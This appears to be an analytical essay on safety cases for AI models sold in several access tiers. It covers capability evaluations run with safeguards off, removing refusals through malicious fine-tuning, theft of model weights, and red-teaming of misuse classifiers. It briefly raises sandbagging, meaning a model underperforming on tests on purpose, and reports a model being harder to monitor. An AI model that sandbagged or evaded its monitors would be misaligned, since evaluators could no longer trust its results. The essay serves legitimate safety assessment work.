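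Developers sometimes use one model as an upper bound on the risk of another. Anthropic assessed that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and on that basis gave it the same protections as the older Opus 4.8. This argument is weaker than the one about tiers. Fable cannot be more capable than Mythos because they have the same weights, but Opus 5 has its own weights, so only test results support the claim that it poses no more risk than Mythos 5.

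### What testers have found with safeguards off

Anthropic said it ran its cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off because the underlying model's capability is most relevant to its risk assessment, and because customers with Mythos access for cybersecurity work get this configuration. It left Fable 5.1 out of the results because Fable's classifiers fired consistently during these tests and redirected the work to Opus 4.8, so Fable scored almost the same as that older model.

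One test uses Firefox 147, whose flaws Mozilla has since patched. The model receives 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model found, and has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Anthropic ran five trials per category. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of the 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The target was the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally surrounds it, so these exploits would not by themselves take over a user's computer.

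ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and leaves several of the engine's defences on. The model gets a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes it, and automatic checkers award up to 16 flags for progress from a simple crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5.1 reached that final stage in 222 of 410 runs.

Both of those tests start from a known bug. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test built on about 830 entry points into open-source software, the model must find a bug in a fully patched program itself and then exploit it. All three models found some flaw in roughly four-fifths of trials, but Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

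For a bounding argument, the OSS-Fuzz result is more useful than the Firefox one. A score of 98% shows that the model can do the task but not how much harder a task it could do, and setting an upper limit requires tests that the model fails. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers because it has not yet seen the model develop novel offensive capabilities, but says the model is getting closer to the upper tier. Some tests of rival models still include tasks that the models fail. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security-testing firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, which use real software and hardware, and none of those rated Elite.

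New models can quickly start passing a test that earlier models failed. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Unlike the institute's earlier simulated networks, it had no weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first tests. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

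*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives the fullest account of the institute's caveats. The result may overstate how the models would do against a defended company from outside, because no security team was watching the network and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The result may also understate what the models can do, because they had no internet access. The institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling" and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts.

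How much these caveats matter depends on the claim. If a model fails despite a head start, that is stronger evidence that it is incapable, but a head start complicates the argument that a model is dangerous. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to devise and carry out a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal, and these models started partway through. The institute nevertheless considers that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, and it plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The remark about Sol does the most damage to inability arguments in general, because Sol's failures looked like evidence of a limit and the people who ran the test won't vouch for that interpretation.

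### How a test can fall short of the model

The first premise holds only if the model tested is the model on sale with its safeguards off. Testers can get this wrong by leaving a safeguard in place. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests connected with advanced cybersecurity work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. The version for approved defenders, which lacks the system-level guardrails, responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for the purpose, responded to 95%. Someone who tested Sol on those requests with only the guardrails off would mostly have measured refusal training, and could easily have mistaken the refusals for a lack of skill.

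Anthropic's cyber tests have a milder form of this problem, because they were run on the final version of Mythos 5.1, which keeps its refusal training. The model scored 98% on Firefox, so refusals evidently lowered its score very little there, but they could matter more on tasks that look plainly malicious.

Developers use helpful-only models to avoid refusals during testing, but these models can still refuse or underperform. In the biology evaluations, the ordinary Mythos 5.1 refused often enough to lower its scores in the red-teaming, the trials with human participants and the automated tests for known weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this significantly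 affects its conclusions.

Some of the evidence from the same evaluations that the model is incapable may come from the way Anthropic prepared it for testing. Red-teamers complained that the model gave overconfident plans, made scaling errors and supplied yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic lists poor technical calibration among its reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It also says that these weaknesses, some of which it saw in the ordinary model too, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant that most participants used. If removing refusals makes a model worse at science, C(k₀) as measured could be lower than what a customer gets. The first inequality would then fail in practice, even though it looks true by definition.

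An earlier snapshot also lacks the last part of training. The AI Security Institute reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had tried The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, ten times and completed it three times. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer snapshot completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved an industrial control network in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, the improvement on the first network could be luck, but the success on the second is harder to explain that way.

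Defenders of the bounding argument can fairly reply that developers should test several versions and take the highest score. The helpful-only version then shows what the model will do when it doesn't refuse, and the final version shows what full training has added. Anthropic does something close to this. It tests multiple snapshots during training, bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it, and ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final version. Trials in which PhD biologists work for 16 hours are more expensive to repeat across versions than automated tests, so their results are the most likely to rest on one imperfect snapshot.

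A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of this in Mythos 5.1. But the company describes the model as one of its most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Tiers with new training, and better tools after the test

When a developer trains a separate model for security customers, the first premise no longer applies at all. GPT-5.6-Cyber isn't GPT-5.6 Sol with something removed. The jump from 2% to 95% shows that it is far more willing to do advanced cyber work, and leaves open whether it is also more skilled. If the extra training adds an amount d of capability, the bound for that tier becomes

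C(k) ≤ C(k₀) + d,

and a test of the general model gives no value for d. The simple answer is to test the specialised model too. "One evaluation covers every tier" then becomes "one evaluation covers every tier with the same weights", which is still a useful saving for Anthropic's products and a much smaller one for OpenAI's. Attackers can train a model further as well if they get hold of its weights, and in that case the developer has no chance to test the result.

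The tools and the computing budget can change even when the weights don't. In half of the ExploitBench runs, the test software told Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised its average from 11.80 flags to 12.61, or about 7%, with no new tools or extra turns allowed. The AI Security Institute plots progress through The Last Ones against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million per attempt, so each result is shown with its budget. A customer with a larger budget or better software than the testers had may get further than they did.

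An author can allow for such gains by widening the margin m or by repeating the tests at intervals. A wider margin makes the argument safer, but fewer models pass, and there is little evidence for choosing its size because a 7% gain from a single prompt is more like a minimum than an estimate. Repeated tests catch a growing capability only after customers have had it for a while. The bound therefore holds only for a limited time, and a safety case that relies on it ought to state when that time ends.

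### Above the danger level

If the measurement is sound but the model is dangerous, the bound no longer supports a safety claim for any tier. The author then has to show how much the safeguards reduce what users can do, and a test with the safeguards off can't show that.

For example, Thesis9 reports that OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. The 12 successes in 12 runs would be the same whether those safeguards stop every attacker or none, and the AI Security Institute warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. OpenAI therefore relied on refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse to protect against cyber abuse when it released Astra, and all of these need their own evidence.

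Fable 5.1's scores are a little more informative about the public tier. They match those of Opus 4.8, so the classifiers react to open requests for exploits. But an attacker would disguise such a request, and benchmark prompts are not disguised.

Results from testing without safeguards still have two uses above the threshold. They show how much depends on the safeguards. If a model can break into a hardened network for $168, its public filter has to be much better than one around a model that can't. The results also come close to directly measuring the least-restricted configuration, which was Anthropic's second reason for testing Mythos 5.1 as it did. A customer approved for the most permissive cyber work gets something near C(k₀), so a safety case for that tier has to rest mainly on who the customer is and how well the customer protects its access.

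The strongest version of this view uses the bound to decide which kind of argument a developer needs. If the model is below the threshold, one argument covers every customer. Otherwise, the developer moves to another kind of argument. This is sensible and saves a lot of work for weaker models, but the products that have tiers are increasingly above the threshold. OpenAI rates the Astra models Critical for cyber. Anthropic treats its leading models as past CB-1 and states uncertainty about its claim that they fall short of CB-2. Developers create vetted tiers mostly because a model has become dangerous in some field, which is when the bound is least useful to them.

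Developers who assume the worst about a model may also stop measuring it carefully. Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is reasonable for deciding whether to apply safeguards, but it leaves less information for deciding how strong they have to be.

### Outside testers and the dispute over Mythos 5.1

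Someone other than the developer needs to check an argument that depends so heavily on one measurement, and an outside tester can't do that with the public product. Running a cyber benchmark on Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's applications would mostly test Opus 4.8. The AI Security Institute therefore tests with cyber classifiers disabled, which OpenAI describes as a way to measure underlying capability. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators model versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

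A tester needs more than access to the model. Before Mythos 5.1 launched, METR assessed the model's ability to automate AI research. METR had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, but it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. To become more confident about the upper limit of the model's capability, it also used a source that it could not disclose. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This is the kind of inability finding that the bounding argument needs, but readers cannot check some of the evidence for it.

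The AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic declined to submit the model, although it had given similar American organisations access. The institute could not get access as a customer either, because Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations for now, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* (Oral, 2026). Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared only Washington would review advanced AI.

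A possible explanation emerged later that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official defended it, saying that the companies are American and that the same policy applies to every new frontier model. On that account, the gap would be due more to government policy than to Anthropic's reluctance. But these models came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so the report doesn't settle why the institute missed that one.

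Anthropic's system cards show the effect on the evidence. The card for Opus 5 included cyber-range tests by the institute. The card for Mythos 5.1, a stronger model, has no outside measurement of cyber capability with safeguards off, and the only outside cyber testing it reports is attacks on Fable's safeguards. The exclusion did not last for OpenAI. According to Constantin, the institute spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute hopes to run other developers' models on Zero Energy too, but it has not yet published a result for Mythos on that network, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies' unsafeguarded models on the same target.

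## The view that the case must cover the weights

The classifiers, monitoring and identity checks around Fable 5.2 run on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A copy of the weights running elsewhere would have none of them. It would keep its refusal training, but a little further training can usually remove that. On this view, access tiers exist only while the developer controls where the model runs. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can decide which safeguards to use, so the safety case has to assume there are none.

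Selling one model in several tiers strengthens the argument for covering the weights. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a thief who stole Fable's would also have Mythos, without the classifiers used on either.

A thief could also do more than remove safeguards. Write W(b) for the most harmful thing an attacker could get done after spending a budget b on altering the weights. Since the attacker can also leave them alone,

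W(b) ≥ C(k₀).

C(k₀), the limit for the unaltered model with its safeguards off, is therefore only a lower limit for someone who can retrain the model, so a case that covers the weights needs a stricter test.

### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer update a filter, close an account or shut the model down. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer also cannot set different safeguards for different customers, so for these models it is hard to dispute that the safety case must cover the weights.

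In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) ask developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning, even if most users could never do that work themselves. A professional team can strip the safeguards once and post the result for anybody to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

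They also want developers to set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open models than in hosted ones. If a developer has already measured the model after harmful fine-tuning, a lower threshold partly counts the same danger twice. But more people can use an open model and nobody monitors them, which is still a decent reason for a wider margin.

### Fine-tuning a model for harm before anyone else does

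Developers of open models have usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the wrong model, because a determined attacker will change the released version first. These OpenAI researchers tried to make the company's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025.

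They first specified an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then removed the model's refusals with extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

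They then trained it for two dangerous fields. For biology, they taught it to research with a web browser and gave it specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols to which another OpenAI model, o3, had deliberately added errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, gave it a terminal and a browser, and blocked pages containing the solutions.

The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Compared with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, it was one point better on a test of tacit knowledge and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. In tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio,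 it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open model.

The cyber training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless they got hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but they would be very noticeable on a live network.

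OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. A fine-tuned version of gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, so the company could make an inability argument that covered the weights. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not substantially advance what the best models could do.

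The estimate of W(b) for gpt-oss is probably too low. The training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But in the comparison with other open models, only gpt-oss was fine-tuned, so it may have added even less than it appeared to.

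The small effect in cybersecurity is also weak evidence about newer models. General weaknesses in long tasks limited gpt-oss, but a model like GPT-6.2 Astra evidently doesn't have them to the same degree, since it could work for hours to break into the Zero Energy network. Running the same evaluation on a model that strong would show OpenAI how far above the danger level it was, and could not support publishing it.

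### Open-weight practice since gpt-oss

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found published results from harmful fine-tuning before release for only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss. Fine-tuning is also just one way to alter a model. Attackers can prune it, merge it with another or edit its internal activity, and testing every combination would cost too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment of open models requires testing under malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

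Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, asks developers to describe the attacker before they run the evaluation, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would be an improvement and take almost no extra work. The gpt-oss study specified skill, infrastructure and money but set no time limit. Time may matter most for published weights, because someone in 2027 can apply that year's methods to a model from 2025.

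Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more customers got access, including through the API. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as a good example, although Z.AI helped write their framework. The early stages work like access tiers and give testers time to find problems. Those limits on access end once anyone can download the weights, so the case for publishing has to hold for everybody from the start.

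Their framework therefore says a developer should publish without restriction only if even uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions would pose an acceptable risk. If the risk is higher but tolerable, the developer should restrict access or release in stages, and if the model crosses a red line, it should suspend the release. A developer that learns after publishing that it misjudged the model can't recall the model, and the remaining defences are hosting platforms, security teams and society at large.

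### Weights on government networks

Some models run where the developer can't see what users do with them, even though the public can't download the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes Claude Gov, a group of models whose extra training for national security work makes them refuse less often. They run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. At the time, the most capable was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every user needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work inside an accredited network, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did.

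The assumption that safeguards are gone is nearly true for a cleared user, since Anthropic has deliberately reduced the refusals and doesn't monitor their use. It is too pessimistic for everyone else, who would first have to get into a classified network. The safety case therefore depends on the clearances, the government's own supervision, and whether anyone could carry out a copy of the weights, and Anthropic controls little of this. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to document how a model would meet its standards even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, which is a sensible minimum for such a case.

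### For a closed model, the argument is about security

If the developer keeps the weights to itself, an attacker has to steal them before choosing the safeguards. The expected harm that theft adds is then

R = Σ pₐ (Hₐ − Bₐ),

where the sum runs over possible attackers a, pₐ is the chance that a gets the weights, Hₐ is the harm a would be expected to do with them, and Bₐ is the harm a would do anyway with whatever else is available. Nobody can fill in these numbers with confidence, but each is something that a safety case should discuss.

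Anthropic's argument has mostly assumed that theft of the weights is unlikely. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concentrates on jailbreaks of the public product. The report lists theft of the weights and misuse of trusted users' exemptions among the routes to harm that the company considered unlikely given its safeguards. A separate security standard was supposed to make theft unlikely. This division is reasonable as long as the security work gets as much scrutiny as the classifiers.

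*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, provides a scale for the security half. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. At level 1, a developer could probably stop amateurs; at level 2, professionals making opportunistic attempts; at level 3, criminal syndicates and insiders; at level 4, routine operations by leading state hacking units; and at level 5, the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

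Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. This target is roughly RAND's level 3, except that it leaves out the most dangerous insiders.

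The company lists ten controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Because the weights take up several terabytes, this limit makes them slow to copy out and gives the security team much longer to notice. To use invented numbers, copying three terabytes would take 40 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but two weeks at 20 megabits per second.

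A list of controls is weaker evidence than a test of whether they stop a skilled attacker. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's later report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic also acknowledged that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop state attackers who use novel chains of exploits. Outside readers can learn which thieves Anthropic means to stop, but they have to trust the company about much of the rest.

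Whether the excluded attackers matter depends on the harm. Anthropic's threat model for known chemical and biological weapons covers individuals and small groups with limited resources, who are unlikely to defeat these controls. Its threat model for novel weapons covers better-resourced actors, such as teams backed by experts, and some of those might be able to steal the weights or get them from a thief. A thief could also sell or publish the weights, which would turn the theft into an open release and make the thief's own intentions largely irrelevant.

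How a developer sets its tiers can affect the chance of theft. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the same August report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it tightens customer checks, limits zero data retention and makes its models harder to copy through their outputs. Each of these makes it harder to get unrestricted use of the model without stealing the weights. A developer that made its public tier safer could therefore make theft more likely, and would miss this if it assessed the public tier and the risk of theft separately.

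### Whether a weights-level standard asks too much

Taken literally, the view would require a developer to show that W(b) was below the danger level for anyone who might get the weights. A model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity could never pass. GPT-6 Cyber would have to come off the market even if every safeguard around it worked perfectly, and the defenders who use it would lose access. Withdrawing it would not remove the danger, because someone could still steal the weights from OpenAI's servers. If the standard makes sense for closed models at all, it is mainly a reason not to train models that would fail it.

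Supporters can reply that hosting a model for customers still adds risk, because it puts copies on more machines, run by providers whose security varies. They can also point out that a theft cannot be undone, because the developer cannot cut off access to a stolen copy as it can with a key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that when contractors obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took the weights.

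Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. Suppose a jailbreak stays open for ten days, while a stolen model stays ahead of anything freely available for six months (about 180 days). If both gave the same people the same help, the theft would do roughly 18 times as much harm, so its expected harm would be greater unless it was at least 18 times less likely. Stolen weights would probably also give more help, since getting past the classifiers often makes the answers worse.

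This justifies demanding much stronger evidence against theft than against a jailbreak, but not assuming the safeguards are gone, which treats theft as certain. A more defensible version of the view would have the safety case's author state who could steal the weights, how likely that is and what they would gain, then add that risk to the risk from the tiers. Anthropic's industry recommendations on known chemical and biological weapons, which cover both product use and theft, come close to this.

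### When open models are a few months behind

The term Bₐ in the formula has been growing because the models attackers can download for free keep improving. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best public closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. According to ai.rud.is, GLM-5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5, but that opinion isn't based on a test. On simulated weapons and intelligence tasks in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, open models usually performed between Sonnet and Mythos-class models, though their capabilities were often still concerning.

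The advantage a thief gains from stolen weights therefore fades, although the theft can't be undone. A thief with a half-year lead could still do a lot of damage. In cybersecurity, vetted defenders are supposed to use those months to find and patch flaws before attackers have a comparable model, and a theft would remove their head start. In biology, Anthropic expects a non-expert's weapons project to need weeks or months of guidance, so half a year could be long enough to finish one. Defence would take much longer. Anthropic argued in a July 2026 statement on open weights that countering a pandemic-level virus would take years even in the best case.

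Measuring a theft only against what is already available can also miss risk that accumulates in small steps, and the same is true of open releases. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring the world to a High or Critical level of risk even if each added little to the one before. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by assessing both how much risk it adds to the risk from other developers and what the total risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

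If the lag Epoch AI estimated holds, downloadable models would match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by about June 2027. After that, stealing its weights would add little, because attackers could download an equally capable model and use it outside any developer's customer tiers.

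## The view that each tier needs its own argument

A developer needs only one argument about theft for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because they share weights. But when people use a model through the developer's own service, the tier determines who has access, which requests the classifiers block and who would notice misuse. Supporters of tier-by-tier arguments conclude that the developer must argue separately that each tier is safe.

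### Why the setting is part of the claim

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which British military projects follow, ties every safety case to "a given application in a given environment". On that basis, a developer can argue only that a model is safe with particular users, safeguards and supervision, not that it is safe in general. A bank's testing team using Mythos and a member of the public using Fable are in different environments.

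Differences between tiers matter more for misuse than for some other risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model can be enough to assess it. To assess misuse, a developer also has to examine the deployment. Anthropic could therefore reasonably assess misaligned behaviour once for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as it did in June, and still need a separate misuse argument for each.

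The arguments for different tiers would rest on different evidence. For the public tier, the developer must show that the safeguards hold against malicious customers. For a trusted tier, where many dangerous requests get through by design, it must show that very few customers are malicious, that outsiders can't take over their accounts, and that somebody would notice abuse in time.

A test designed for one tier can be meaningless in another. A red team trying to get a working exploit out of Mythos under Red Team Access would probably succeed quickly, because customers join that tier to develop exploits. The same result would be alarming for Fable, but it would be almost no evidence about whether Red Team Access is safe.

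*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers of access. Anyone may use the lowest tier anonymously. Users of the middle tier register, and the provider records what they do. The top tier is for vetted organisations, with full logging and contractual accountability. The evidence available for a safety case therefore changes with the terms of access. A developer can't cite its customers' identities in the case for an anonymous tier, or a classifier in the case for a tier where it has switched that classifier off.

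### One core argument with branches

The tiers can have separate arguments within one document. The UK Ministry of Defence lets a project write one safety case report for "several minor variations of a system", with an appendix for each variant or a matrix showing which parts are compatible. Whether Mythos is a minor variation of Fable depends on the hazard. The cyber tiers keep the biology restrictions, so the difference is small for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, Mythos lacks the safeguards that the public argument depends on, so an appendix would have to do more than note the change.

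Engineers have a more developed method for product lines, which are families of products built from shared parts. *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines* (Habli and Kelly, 2010) divides the safety case into core modules that every product shares and variable modules that depend on the options a customer chooses. It identifies four ways in which a variation can change the argument. Applied to Anthropic's products, these would look roughly as follows.

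| What varies | Public tier | Trusted cyber tier |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its setting | Any paying customer, with strict classifiers | Verified security staff, with looser cyber classifiers |
| The hazards | A malicious customer gets past the filters | A malicious employee, or an outsider with a stolen account |
| The measures against them | Refusals, classifiers, account bans | Vetting, monitoring, account security |
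| How the developer carries them out | An older model answers flagged requests | Identity or business checks, multi-factor authentication, data retention |

Habli and Kelly's main example is a line of control systems for aircraft engines. The sensors that measure the temperature and pressure of incoming air can be passive or smart, and either way the engineers must show that the readings reach the controller safely. For smart sensors, they cite how the shared data bus keeps signals apart, and for passive sensors, they cite redundant pipes. An argument contract connects the claim to its support by recording what the higher-level argument relies on and what the lower-level one guarantees. Engineers can then swap the sensors without rewriting the argument about the engine.

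An AI developer could use the same structure. The core would contain the capability tests with safeguards off, the misalignment assessment and the argument about theft. Each branch would support the same top-level claim, such as "very few malicious people get serious help with a cyberattack from this tier", using classifiers in the public branch and vetting in the trusted one. GPT-6 Cyber has its own weights, so it would share less of its core with GPT-6 Astra.

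In another of Habli and Kelly's examples, some aircraft makers want an extra interlock to stop the thrust reversers from deploying in flight, and others don't. With or without it, the failure rate must not exceed one per billion flight hours. AI developers also vary safeguards between tiers, but they have published no common figure that every tier must meet.

### How many arguments the tiers require

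An obvious objection is that separate settings combine into many tiers. Four cyber settings (the public baseline and Anthropic's three levels), two biology settings and two data retention settings make 16 combinations, although Anthropic doesn't necessarily sell them all. The choice of cloud would add more. Anthropic also adjusts its classifiers every few months.

In *Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2019) address a much worse version of this problem. They consider it feasible to write a safety case for each configuration in aerospace, where there are few, but not for cars and trucks, which can have hundreds of thousands. Their example is the fuel gauge in Scania's trucks, which matters for safety because a driver who unexpectedly runs out of fuel loses the engine and, with it, the power steering.

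Every component and requirement is labelled with the configurations it applies to. Each component also has a contract that states what it guarantees if its surroundings satisfy a given assumption. When the contracts fit together and each component meets its own, every configuration meets the overall requirement, so nobody has to test each complete truck.

For the AI example, this could reduce 16 arguments to eight, with four about cyber settings, two about biology and two about retention. The reduction depends on the settings not interacting, and some of them do. A developer that does not store traffic is less likely to spot a biologist who asks for one step in making a weapon each week, so the biology argument changes with the retention setting. An author would have to find such interactions and argue about those combinations separately.

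Frequent changes are also a problem, but a branching case makes them easier to handle. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that keeps one case for a whole product line and, after a change, identifies which parts of the argument engineers need to revise for which products. The paper demonstrates the software on a line of medical devices. When Anthropic let Fable's users search for software vulnerabilities, this kind of analysis would have flagged the public cyber branch for revision but not the biology branches. If the model's weights had changed, it would have flagged almost the whole case.

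These methods work best when engineers understand how each variation affects safety. Habli and Kelly warn that theirs is unsuitable for novel and complex applications in poorly understood domains, which describes advanced AI. Engineers can check whether a data bus keeps signals apart, but they can only estimate how often a classifier blocks dangerous requests, and an estimate that it blocks most of them can become wrong when someone finds wording that it misses. The structure still helps an author see which claims depend on which safeguards, but it can't provide the certainty that engineers have about their components.

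### From red-teaming results to a risk estimate

The public branch needs a way to turn attacks on the safeguards into a statement about risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, develop one for a hypothetical AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. They argue that, with safeguards, the expected large-scale harm from the assistant stays below a chosen limit. They assume the attacker is a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

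Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a person would need to ask. Paid red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each person gets through for the time spent. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and adds time to their score. It doesn't ban their accounts during the test because constant bans would make the results erratic. A second red team estimates how much time to add by finding ways around the identity checks meant to keep banned users out.

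The developer then needs to know how many people would give up. Write N for the number of attempts a year, D for the damage from a successful one, f(t) for how would-be attackers are spread over the time t that they will invest, and p(t) for the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The risk is

annual harm = N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change p(t). Suppose that a user of the unprotected model gets Q requests answered a day, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), which comes from the red team's results. If p₀ is the chance of success with the unprotected model and p₁ the chance with the protected one, then

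p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. In a hypothetical case, someone who needs 200 answers and gets ten a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards, or in 80 days if evading the safeguards takes another 60. Anyone who would give up after a month would then not finish. The developer subtracts the harm that would happen without the assistant and compares the remainder, which is the assistant's own contribution, with the developer's limit.

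The developer keeps red-teaming after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is heading over the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough. They call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

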